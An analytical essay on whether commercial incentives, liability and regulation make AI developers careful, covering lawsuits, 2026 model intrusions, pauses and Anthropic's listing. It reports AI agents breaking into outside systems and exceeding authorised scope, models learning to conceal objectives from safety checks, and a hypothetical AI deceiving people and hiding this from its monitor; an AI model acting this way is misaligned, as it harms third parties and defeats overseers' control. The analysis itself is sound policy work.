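| Intrusions disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and Google, 2026 | Outside organisations | For Anthropic, weeks of suspended tests and training |

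Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of them. Other families also sued. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations, and so lost part of its audience. Two months later Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms.

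The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, brought a similar case against OpenAI, which denied responsibility. If OpenAI paid $100 million in each of ten such cases, a very large sum for an individual death, the total of $1 billion would be 2% of a year's revenue at $50 billion. Avoiding that expense would justify a good deal of work on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but paying it would not threaten the company.

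The people in Grok's pictures had even less power over the developer, because many of them were not its customers. Users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for a time, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. In the same weeks, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. The scandal did not prevent the company from raising this money, but investors had presumably agreed to provide most of it beforehand, so the timing doesn't mean that they were indifferent to the scandal.

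The developers mainly lost time to the intrusions of 2026. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it suspended more training after disclosing that agents had probed government websites. A developer can still sell its existing models during a pause in training, so what it loses is the revenue that later models would have earned. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, a two-week delay costs about $385 million. The loss could be much larger if the developer is in a close race with a rival.

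That may well be more than Hugging Face lost. If so, the intrusions resemble the Cruise accident, and the images resemble the ordinary externality. A developer's losses seem to depend on whether an accident interrupts its own work, and only loosely on how many people the accident hurts. This is only a first impression, because there are few cases and most of the figures are secret. This pattern would help explain why a company might react more strongly to a break-in that exposed a weakness in its controls than to a larger number of injuries among strangers.

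A developer can also face legal costs before any disaster happens. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If such a claim succeeded, companies would have to pay for creating a risk as well as for any damage it causes.

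### Growth in the same months

The two largest independent developers kept growing through all of this. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* relays a Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. But Axios had put the figure at nearly $70 billion in September. Both figures are well above the roughly $40 billion that newspapers reported in August, a month after the Hugging Face intrusion.

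Anthropic's revenue rose to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $2.5 billion a year earlier. On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq, selling shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that this valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that buyers had access to a prospectus with 93 pages of risks, which cited the recent security incidents as an example.

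Nobody knows how the companies would have done without the accidents. OpenAI's revenue, for example, might have grown even faster. So the figures don't show that customers and investors are indifferent to safety.

Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter. Together with the nine-month total, this implies growth of about 140% in the second quarter. Growth slowed sharply, then, in the quarter in which Anthropic first disclosed its intrusions. Someone could cite this slowdown as evidence that accidents drive customers away just as easily as an opponent could cite the listing as evidence that they don't.

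There are better explanations for the slowdown than the accidents. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, customers' objections to data retention rules, and the time of year. OpenAI had the more notorious accident that summer but reportedly grew quickly after it released Astra. The quality of the models probably mattered more than the accidents, but the accidents could have reduced Anthropic's growth by a few percentage points without anyone being able to tell.

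Share prices are also hard to interpret because they combine expected growth and expected risk in one number. Suppose an investor thinks Anthropic would be worth $2.19 trillion if nothing went badly wrong, but sees a 20% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless. That investor would pay $1.75 trillion for the whole company. Another investor who ignored disasters but expected slower growth could arrive at the same price, so we can't tell from the closing price which of them was buying.

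A developer's share price can rise after an accident even when investors fully account for the accident's cost. If a new model raises the company's expected value by 30% and an accident with that model lowers it by 5% at the same time, the company is worth 23.5% more than before.

The first-day jump in the share price is even weaker evidence about safety. Anthropic set the offer price on Wednesday and the shares closed 17% higher on Thursday, but its safety record had not changed overnight. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National, so some had to buy on the exchange. The shares also fell 13% between the opening and the close, which The Paypers, citing Reuters, attributes to investors taking early profits.

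Earlier movements in the expected valuation had several causes too. The Paypers reports that would-be buyers thought the company might be worth $2 trillion in early October, cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and went lower when technology shares fell in November. The prospectus also came out in October, and its pages on risk may have led some buyers to lower their estimates, but this effect can't be distinguished from that of disappointment about revenue.

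Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can run an event study on its next accident, but one accident won't be enough to measure the cost. A loss of 0.7%, as in the car recalls, would be about $12 billion at the closing valuation, yet it would be too small to distinguish from price swings like those of the first day. Researchers would need dozens of accidents at several listed developers, and OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

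Even if a developer's share price accurately reflected every risk to the company, it would account only for shareholders' losses. The developer's models could still do great harm to other people.

### One developer's accident, everyone's reputation

Researchers can't observe how a company would have done without an accident, so they usually compare it with similar companies that didn't have one. This understates the loss if the accident hurts those companies too. Jarrell and Peltzman found that recalls also cost the shareholders of competing manufacturers, though this result shares the weaknesses of the rest of their study. If one AI developer's shares fell by 5% after an accident and its rivals' fell by 4%, comparing them would show a loss of only one percentage point.

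Anthropic warns in its prospectus that an incident at any leading developer could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warns that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that Anthropic's own may not fully reduce, NDTV Profit reports. The commercial incentive as defined here includes the loss of frightened customers but not the fear of new laws.

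Shared reputation weakens each company's reason to be careful. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of causing an accident, and any accident costs each of them $400 million in lost sales. A developer could remove its own risk with a precaution costing $100 million. The table shows the results for one developer, in millions of dollars.

| Who takes the precaution | Its spending | Its expected loss | Total cost |
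|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Only this developer | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| Only the other four | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| All five | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each developer saves $60 million by not taking the precaution, whatever the others do. All five therefore skip it and end up paying $200 million each, when they could have paid $100 million. A rule requiring all five to take the precaution would leave every company better off, even without counting any benefit to the public. If customers blamed only the company responsible, and it alone lost the whole $2 billion, each developer would take the precaution without a rule.

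Whether an accident hurts mainly the developer responsible or the whole industry probably depends on the kind of accident. When a chatbot gives bad advice about refunds, the customer can switch to a rival, and the careless developer bears most of the loss. Waymo, too, kept expanding after Cruise's accident. But if a model helped someone cause a catastrophe, few people would be reassured that a different company had made the model they use. Commercial incentives are therefore likely to be weakest for preventing the accidents that frighten the public most, which are also the ones where developers have the most to gain from common rules.

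Reputation can also influence when companies admit a problem. The University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes a study of 3,117 car recalls between 1966 and 2013, of which 73% came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with 7.6 recalls following the first. The researchers conclude that manufacturers delay recalls to avoid being the first in the news, while owners keep driving the defective cars.

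The AI intrusions of 2026 also came to light close together. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models two weeks later. OpenAI's trouble may have prompted other developers to search their records, which would be a useful effect of bad publicity. But a developer that already knew of an intrusion would have had the same reason as a car manufacturer to wait for someone else to disclose first. A common deadline for reporting serious incidents would remove the advantage of waiting, and a developer that reported promptly would no longer be alone in the news.

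## How developers weigh safety against revenue

In 2026, several developers gave up sales by delaying models or refusing contracts over safety concerns. These decisions are better evidence of their priorities than anything their executives said, because a statement about safety costs a developer almost nothing.

But a developer can make an expensive safety decision for commercial reasons. Suppose its next model would earn it an extra $10 billion a year, and a six-week delay would give it time to protect the model's weights. The delay would cost about $1.15 billion. If theft of the weights would cost the developer $20 billion, the delay pays for itself as long as it lowers the chance of theft by at least 5.8 percentage points. If the theft would cost society as a whole $100 billion, the delay would be worthwhile for society if it lowered the chance by at least 1.2 points, leaving aside what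 customers lose by waiting. A developer that accepted the delay for a 3-point reduction would be putting other people's losses ahead of its own profit, but outsiders almost never know these numbers.

The last column of the table is therefore a judgement, based on what each developer stood to lose.

| Decision in 2026 | Cost to the developer | Would a company that cared only about profit have done it? |
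|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Some trust | Yes |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Federal sales and a long legal dispute | Probably not |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Part of its lead, by its own account | Perhaps not |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments | Some weeks of training | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training twice | Weeks of work on its best models | Yes, at least the first time |
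| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of one upgrade | Probably |
| Meta delays Muse | Unknown | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks | Possibly |

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

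*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that competition turned the pledge into a liability. It also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. That round closed on 12 February, before the new policy took effect, so the timing is poor evidence that investors demanded the change, though they may have known it was coming.

The new condition resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. A developer with such a policy can pause when it is far ahead, but the policy no longer requires it to stop when the race is close, which is when the model predicts the greatest danger.

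OpenAI's safeguards depend on rivals in a different way. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the danger. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face intrusion, so the clause may not last in this form.

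Both policies assume that one careful developer can do little about a harm that a rival will cause anyway. This is convincing for some dangers. If criminals can already write malware with a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI mostly lead them to use that model instead. The assumption is much less convincing for loss of control, because each additional dangerous system adds another chance of disaster.

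If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful one could lower the standard for all the others. The threat of matching a rival's carelessness might deter the rival, but only if the rival minds others becoming careless too, and a newcomer with little to lose probably wouldn't.

### Pauses after an accident

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, shortly after its agents broke into another company's systems. It had good commercial reasons to stop. Another intrusion could have led to lawsuits, and few businesses would buy agents from a developer that could not contain its own.

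NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that a mistake in tests with an outside partner left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, and that four of them reached real computer systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Commercial incentives alone could explain this response, since a factory would also stop a faulty machine whether or not its owners cared about the public good.

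OpenAI's second pause, in September, is harder to explain this way because it had no fixed end. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training its latest models only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

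Customers would have disliked that fault as much as the public would. A company cannot give an agent access to its accounts if the agent may enter other systems, so this case fits the view that unsafe AI does not sell. But shelving the model cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could go on selling it. By late October, thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2. Holding back a new flagship while customers were leaving for a rival would be a harder test of the company's priorities.

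Meta's case is the least informative. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited safety and security concerns for delaying the company's Muse model, while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. That also made the delay an argument for leaving such decisions to companies. Developers routinely postpone products that aren't ready, and without details of the fault or the length of the delay, nobody can tell whether Meta gave up anything for safety.

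### Refusing a customer

In the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

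The direct loss was probably small. A contract the size of the Pentagon's $200 million deal with xAI would be about 0.6% of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026. The threat to its other business was much larger. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, two corporate customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Both also sell to the Pentagon. If the designation had driven them away, Anthropic would have lost about $7 billion a year.

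Nothing on that scale seems to have happened, since Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of a year earlier. But Nolan reports that the company still warns that the case could seriously damage its reputation whatever the outcome, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic's refusal of the federal government's terms is the clearest case of a developer taking a commercial risk for the sake of third parties. A company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the terms. The people under surveillance would not have been Anthropic's customers, and the government could hurt the company in ways that they could not. The refusal may have won Anthropic some admirers among customers and researchers, but the company could hardly have relied on their support to outweigh a dispute with the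 government.

Refusing one customer is also easier than stopping the development of new models. Anthropic could estimate the federal sales it would lose, and losing them would not make its products worse. A long pause could leave it with an inferior model and put all its sales at risk. This difference may explain why it kept one promise in February and dropped the other.

### Delays without an accident

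Anthropic held back its Mythos models because attackers could use them, and at first gave access only to people who defend computer systems. The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. He was replying to a critic of Anthropic's safety record, and nobody outside the company can check the estimate, but it is consistent with Daniela Amodei's account of customers who wanted the models sooner. Anthropic had some commercial reason to wait because it would have shared the blame for a major attack, though the victims would have borne most of the damage.

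In another delay, announced by Dario Amodei on 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

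According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

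Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. At the company's first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion, that rise would be worth about $120 billion, roughly a hundred times the cost of the six-week delay in the earlier example. A supporter of the commercial view might conclude that investors reward caution.

Investors may not have been rewarding Anthropic for the delay. Part of the news was old, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pre-training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that its AI had found ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them and some experts dismissed them, but they may have excited investors. A company that pauses training can also use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers. One morning of trading isn't enough to tell these explanations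 apart. If investors did reward the delay, it was good for business, so it wouldn't prove that Anthropic had put safety before money.

### What a prospectus can show

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that either too much caution or too little could hurt its business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the company's warning that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. NDTV adds that pauses in training could delay revenue and cause the company to fall behind. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic also warned that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release, which could force it to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

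Such warnings have a legal purpose. American investors can sue a company if its prospectus leaves out an important risk, and a clear warning helps the company defend itself if the risk comes true. Adding another warning has almost no downside, so lawyers include remote dangers along with likely ones. We therefore can't tell from the statement that safety measures may slow growth whether anyone at Anthropic expects them to, or by how much. The length of the list is not much more informative. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, but some of the difference may come from the lawyers' habits.

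Statements about the past are more useful, because a company can't defend a false one by saying it was only a possibility. Examples include the delay of more than a month and the four models that reached outside systems. Admissions that make the product look worse are also fairly credible, because a company trying only to sell shares would prefer to leave them out. In one that Nolan reports, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

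A prospectus is a sales document, and in thezvi's reading, Anthropic uses its own to play down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Thezvi thinks the company does this to look as much like a normal company as possible. He also concludes that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI models helping to build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

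Five weeks later Amodei called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. The plan and the warning can both be sincere if people remain involved. But every step Anthropic hands over to its models makes development faster, so the company has a financial reason to limit human involvement.

### A pledge with no outside judge

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

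Like Apollo Research, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows it to keep this promise but doesn't require it to. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven founders effectively choose the other three. The founders can also dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders supports them.

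According to thezvi, the founders share a special class of stock that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't outvote them to begin or end a pause. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model.

Founders and employees have some financial reason to avoid long delays. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. If a long delay cut the share price by 5%, each founder would lose at least $1 billion and the employees together almost $12 billion.

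Anthropic's bills also limit how long it can delay a model for safety work. The New Republic puts the company's commitments for computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel. That averages $47.5 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue in the year to September. Revenue at the rate of its latest quarter would cover the bill, but only if customers kept buying. Anthropic signed these contracts before it knew which future models would need more safety work, and the contracts will make every long delay more expensive.

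Critics doubt that the pledge means much. Anima International's *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's corporate documents and behaviour indicate a different mission, to develop advanced AI for commercial and strategic reasons. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Huamani's (2026) *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September, had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

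Critics who say that nothing binds Anthropic are mostly right about the pledge. It has no test that an outsider could apply, because Anthropic decides when it is confident enough. A binding version would specify the evidence required, let someone else judge it, and set the consequences of failure.

Staff may be a stronger check than the trust, since a developer needs researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's account that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. Competition for staff could plausibly raise safety this way, and it counts as a commercial incentive because good researchers are expensive to lose. But Amodei names no company that changed its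 conduct, and a recruit who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its principles. An employee with millions of dollars in shares may also be less willing to leave over a rushed release.

### How much goes to safety

Developers publish very little about the share of their resources that goes to safety. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI's risks, but he gives no number.

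In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but that figure presumably includes salespeople and lawyers, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many people work in these areas in total. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Fixing them may have greatly improved security, or the problems may have been trivial.

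Any such share depends heavily on what counts as safety. The table imagines a developer with 1,000 technical staff.

| Work counted as safety | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 50 | 5% |
| The above, plus misuse monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities | 110 | 11% |
| The above, plus security | 200 | 20% |
| The above, plus training on human feedback and other work on reliability | 350 | 35% |

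The developer could truthfully report any of these figures. Readers would learn little about protection for third parties from the last figure, because most of the additional people do work that customers pay for anyway.

A fixed pledge of computing power can also become a smaller share of the total as a developer grows. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to safety work, spread over four years. If a developer with 100 units made the same promise, its safety team would get 5 units a year. If the developer's total grew to 300 units after a year, the team's share would be under 2%, even if the company kept its promise.

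Budgets can also omit the biggest loss from a decision. If 150 reassigned employees cost Anthropic $2 million each a year, the total would be $300 million, less than 1% of its revenue in the year to September. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale. The company can easily afford the salaries, but it gives up the work those people would have done on its next model, and perhaps some of its lead.

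### Slowing down together

Amodei told *Fortune* in 2025 that businesses value trust and reliability. In a later essay, published in September, he blamed "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making AI's risks worse. Both can be true, since customers may reward a reliable model and still leave a developer that delivers it late. But the essay's claim is hard to reconcile with the view that the market alone will make AI safe.

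NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes the three steps the essay proposed. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and let them publish what they find. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with limited exemptions from antitrust law, which normally forbids rivals to restrict competition. Third, governments would seek agreements with other countries, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and thezvi's review of the prospectus concludes that the company expects the other two to happen across the industry or not at all.

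A company might want all developers to delay their releases for safety, even if it would lose money by delaying alone. Suppose each of three developers would lose $2 billion by postponing its next model for two months. One that waited alone would also lose $5 billion in sales to the other two and save $1 billion in expected accident costs, leaving it $6 billion worse off. If all three waited, none would lose sales to the others. If an accident at one would hurt all three, each developer's caution would also save every developer $1 billion. Each would then save $3 billion in expected accident costs and, after subtracting the $2 billion lost to the delay, be $1 billion better off.

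The agreement would be fragile, though, because a developer that kept going while the others waited could take their customers. Amodei therefore asks for legislation in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Diario TI reports the argument that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. In the essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

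Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference in November that the rivalry among AI developers was a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and a bad thing, according to NPR. Outside evaluators could reduce that uncertainty. If they were free to publish, they could tell the public when a developer had gone ahead despite serious doubts, and rivals would learn whether it was keeping its agreements. Bringing in evaluators is therefore a sensible first step for a company that wants others to slow down too, and far cheaper than a long pause.

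Anthropic slowed down on its own in November, but by less than it wants the law to require. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it to help develop future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's trial delay is therefore between about a sixth and a quarter of the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This ratio is a rough measure of how much competition reduces its caution, at least during the trial.

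Even the slower pace would be faster than before. On the day of the listing, Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now do 200. He said Anthropic might drive at 90 and use the remaining capacity to build its models properly.

Opponents see such proposals as a way to protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that if rules apply only to developers that can afford large legal teams, those developers will write the rules and, in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, "close the club behind them". He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it.

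The economics partly supports this suspicion. If each of the three developers in the example also saved $4 billion by training less, they would all profit from waiting even if the delay didn't improve safety. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Amodei says a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards, and the evaluators could check whether they did.

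His proposals would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the charge that they are meant to keep newcomers out. But a small company that grew large enough to threaten the leaders would then come under the rules, just when it needed to move quickly.

The proposed waiting period would mostly restrict whichever developer was ahead, because it would apply only to models much more capable than existing ones. An established leader should dislike it, since rivals could catch up during the wait, but a developer that had just lost its lead might not. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents, a market that has been central to Anthropic's success. Amodei published his second essay twelve days later. His support for the rule will be more convincing if it continues when Anthropic has the best model.

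## Liability, insurance and regulation

Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict developers directly, while another approach is to let them decide what to do but make carelessness more expensive. The fourth view is that profit-seeking companies would be careful enough if the law made them pay for the harm they cause, or required someone with the right incentives to supervise them. People who hold this view can accept that a company that would bear only $1 billion of a $10 billion loss spends too little on safety. In principle, the company would spend the right amount if it had to bear the whole loss, but courts, insurers and regulators may not be able to make it do so.

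### Four tests for choosing between damages and rules

Liability makes a company pay after it has harmed someone, whereas safety regulation sets rules in advance. The economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations that help decide which works better. They are, according to Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*:

- whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk
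- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether it would face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

The first test, whether developers or regulators have better information, mostly favours liability for AI. A developer knows far more about its own model and the cost of another safeguard than an official writing a rule for the whole industry. But governments sometimes know more, for example about which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal model weights. And developers often can't estimate how likely a serious failure is.

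The second test favours regulation for any disaster that would bankrupt the developer. The result of the third test depends on the victim. A business whose AI agent deletes its files knows whom to sue, but someone who loses their savings to a fluent message impersonating a bank probably doesn't know that a model wrote it, let alone which one.

Liability has a cost advantage over regulation because courts get involved only after an accident. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that officials ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has come to harm. Inspecting every travel agency with a chatbot would be very expensive, but inspecting the few companies that train the most capable models would cost little compared with the harm those models could do.

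Shavell concluded that liability suits typical accidents that lead to lawsuits, but that activities with serious risks to health or the environment also need direct regulation. By that reasoning, courts can deal with a false promise of a refund, but a model that could help someone build a weapon needs regulation.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) models the first three tests mathematically. In Shavell's model, each company knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows only how the risks vary across companies, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Under liability, each company responds to its own risk but takes too little care, because some victims never sue and some companies can't pay.

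Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of an accident, and the first $10 million of precautions would halve that chance, as in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example. An accident would do $400 million of harm at one developer and $10 billion at the other. Both could pay for the harm, but they would have to pay damages for only some accidents. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| How the law controls the risk | Low-risk developer spends | High-risk developer spends | Spending plus everyone's expected harm |
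|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spending | 10 | 90 | 220 |
| Liability, 64% of accidents lead to damages | 6 | 70 | 226 |
| The same, plus a minimum standard of 10 | 10 | 70 | 225 |
| Liability, 16% of accidents lead to damages | 0 | 30 | 320 |
| One standard of 62 for both, no liability | 62 | 62 | 268 |

Liability does better than the best single standard when most victims collect damages, and adding a low minimum standard improves the result slightly. When few victims collect damages, the single standard does much better, and adding liability to it changes nothing because the threat of damages would not lead either developer to spend more than $62 million.

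Shavell found that combining liability with regulation is generally best unless the threat of damages is complete or very weak. When both apply, the regulatory standard can be lower than it would be without liability, because liability leads the riskier companies to exceed it. The percentages in the example are invented, but harm to paying customers is probably closer to the 64% case, and fraud against strangers closer to the 16% case.

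### Paying for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil believes that liability could be the main way to govern AI risks, even catastrophic ones. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had argued that tort law, which makes people pay for the harm they wrongfully cause, should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers create risks they don't bear.

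Weil would first make developers strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under the more common rule of negligence, a company pays only if it was careless.

The difference between negligence and strict liability matters most for new safeguards. Suppose a developer could prevent $20 million of expected harm with a $5 million method that no other company uses. A court applying negligence would probably not find the developer careless for leaving it out, so the developer would save $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer would be liable for the harm, so leaving the method out would lose it $15 million overall. Weil argues that this gives developers a reason to look for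 better safety methods, whereas regulators can usually require only methods that already work.

Strict liability still can't make a company pay more than it has. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil assumes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a disaster, courts charge for that risk through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

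In Weil's example, an AI system has to run a trial of a risky drug but can't find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its operators and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

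American courts would be reluctant to award such punitive damages today, because they normally require malice or recklessness and are wary of punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. In the example, the punitive award is 200 times larger. Weil answers that state courts can change these rules, and that legislatures could do so sooner and more clearly. Developers would then know before the first case what damages to expect, and that expectation affects their decisions.

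The calculation also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2% they would rise to $20 billion. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem but points out that regulators face it too, since they need some estimate of the risk to decide how strict a rule should be. A jury would at least know how the system had failed. This is fair, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate for the whole industry, while two juries could reach very different figures for similar systems.

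A more serious difficulty is that a catastrophe may come without a near miss, as Weil acknowledges. An award of $2 billion gives the developer the right incentive only if every system this dangerous first causes a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion. If fewer than one in 400 did, the necessary award would exceed $800 billion, the value of the company in Dean Ball's example, and the developer would be judgment-proof for near misses as well.

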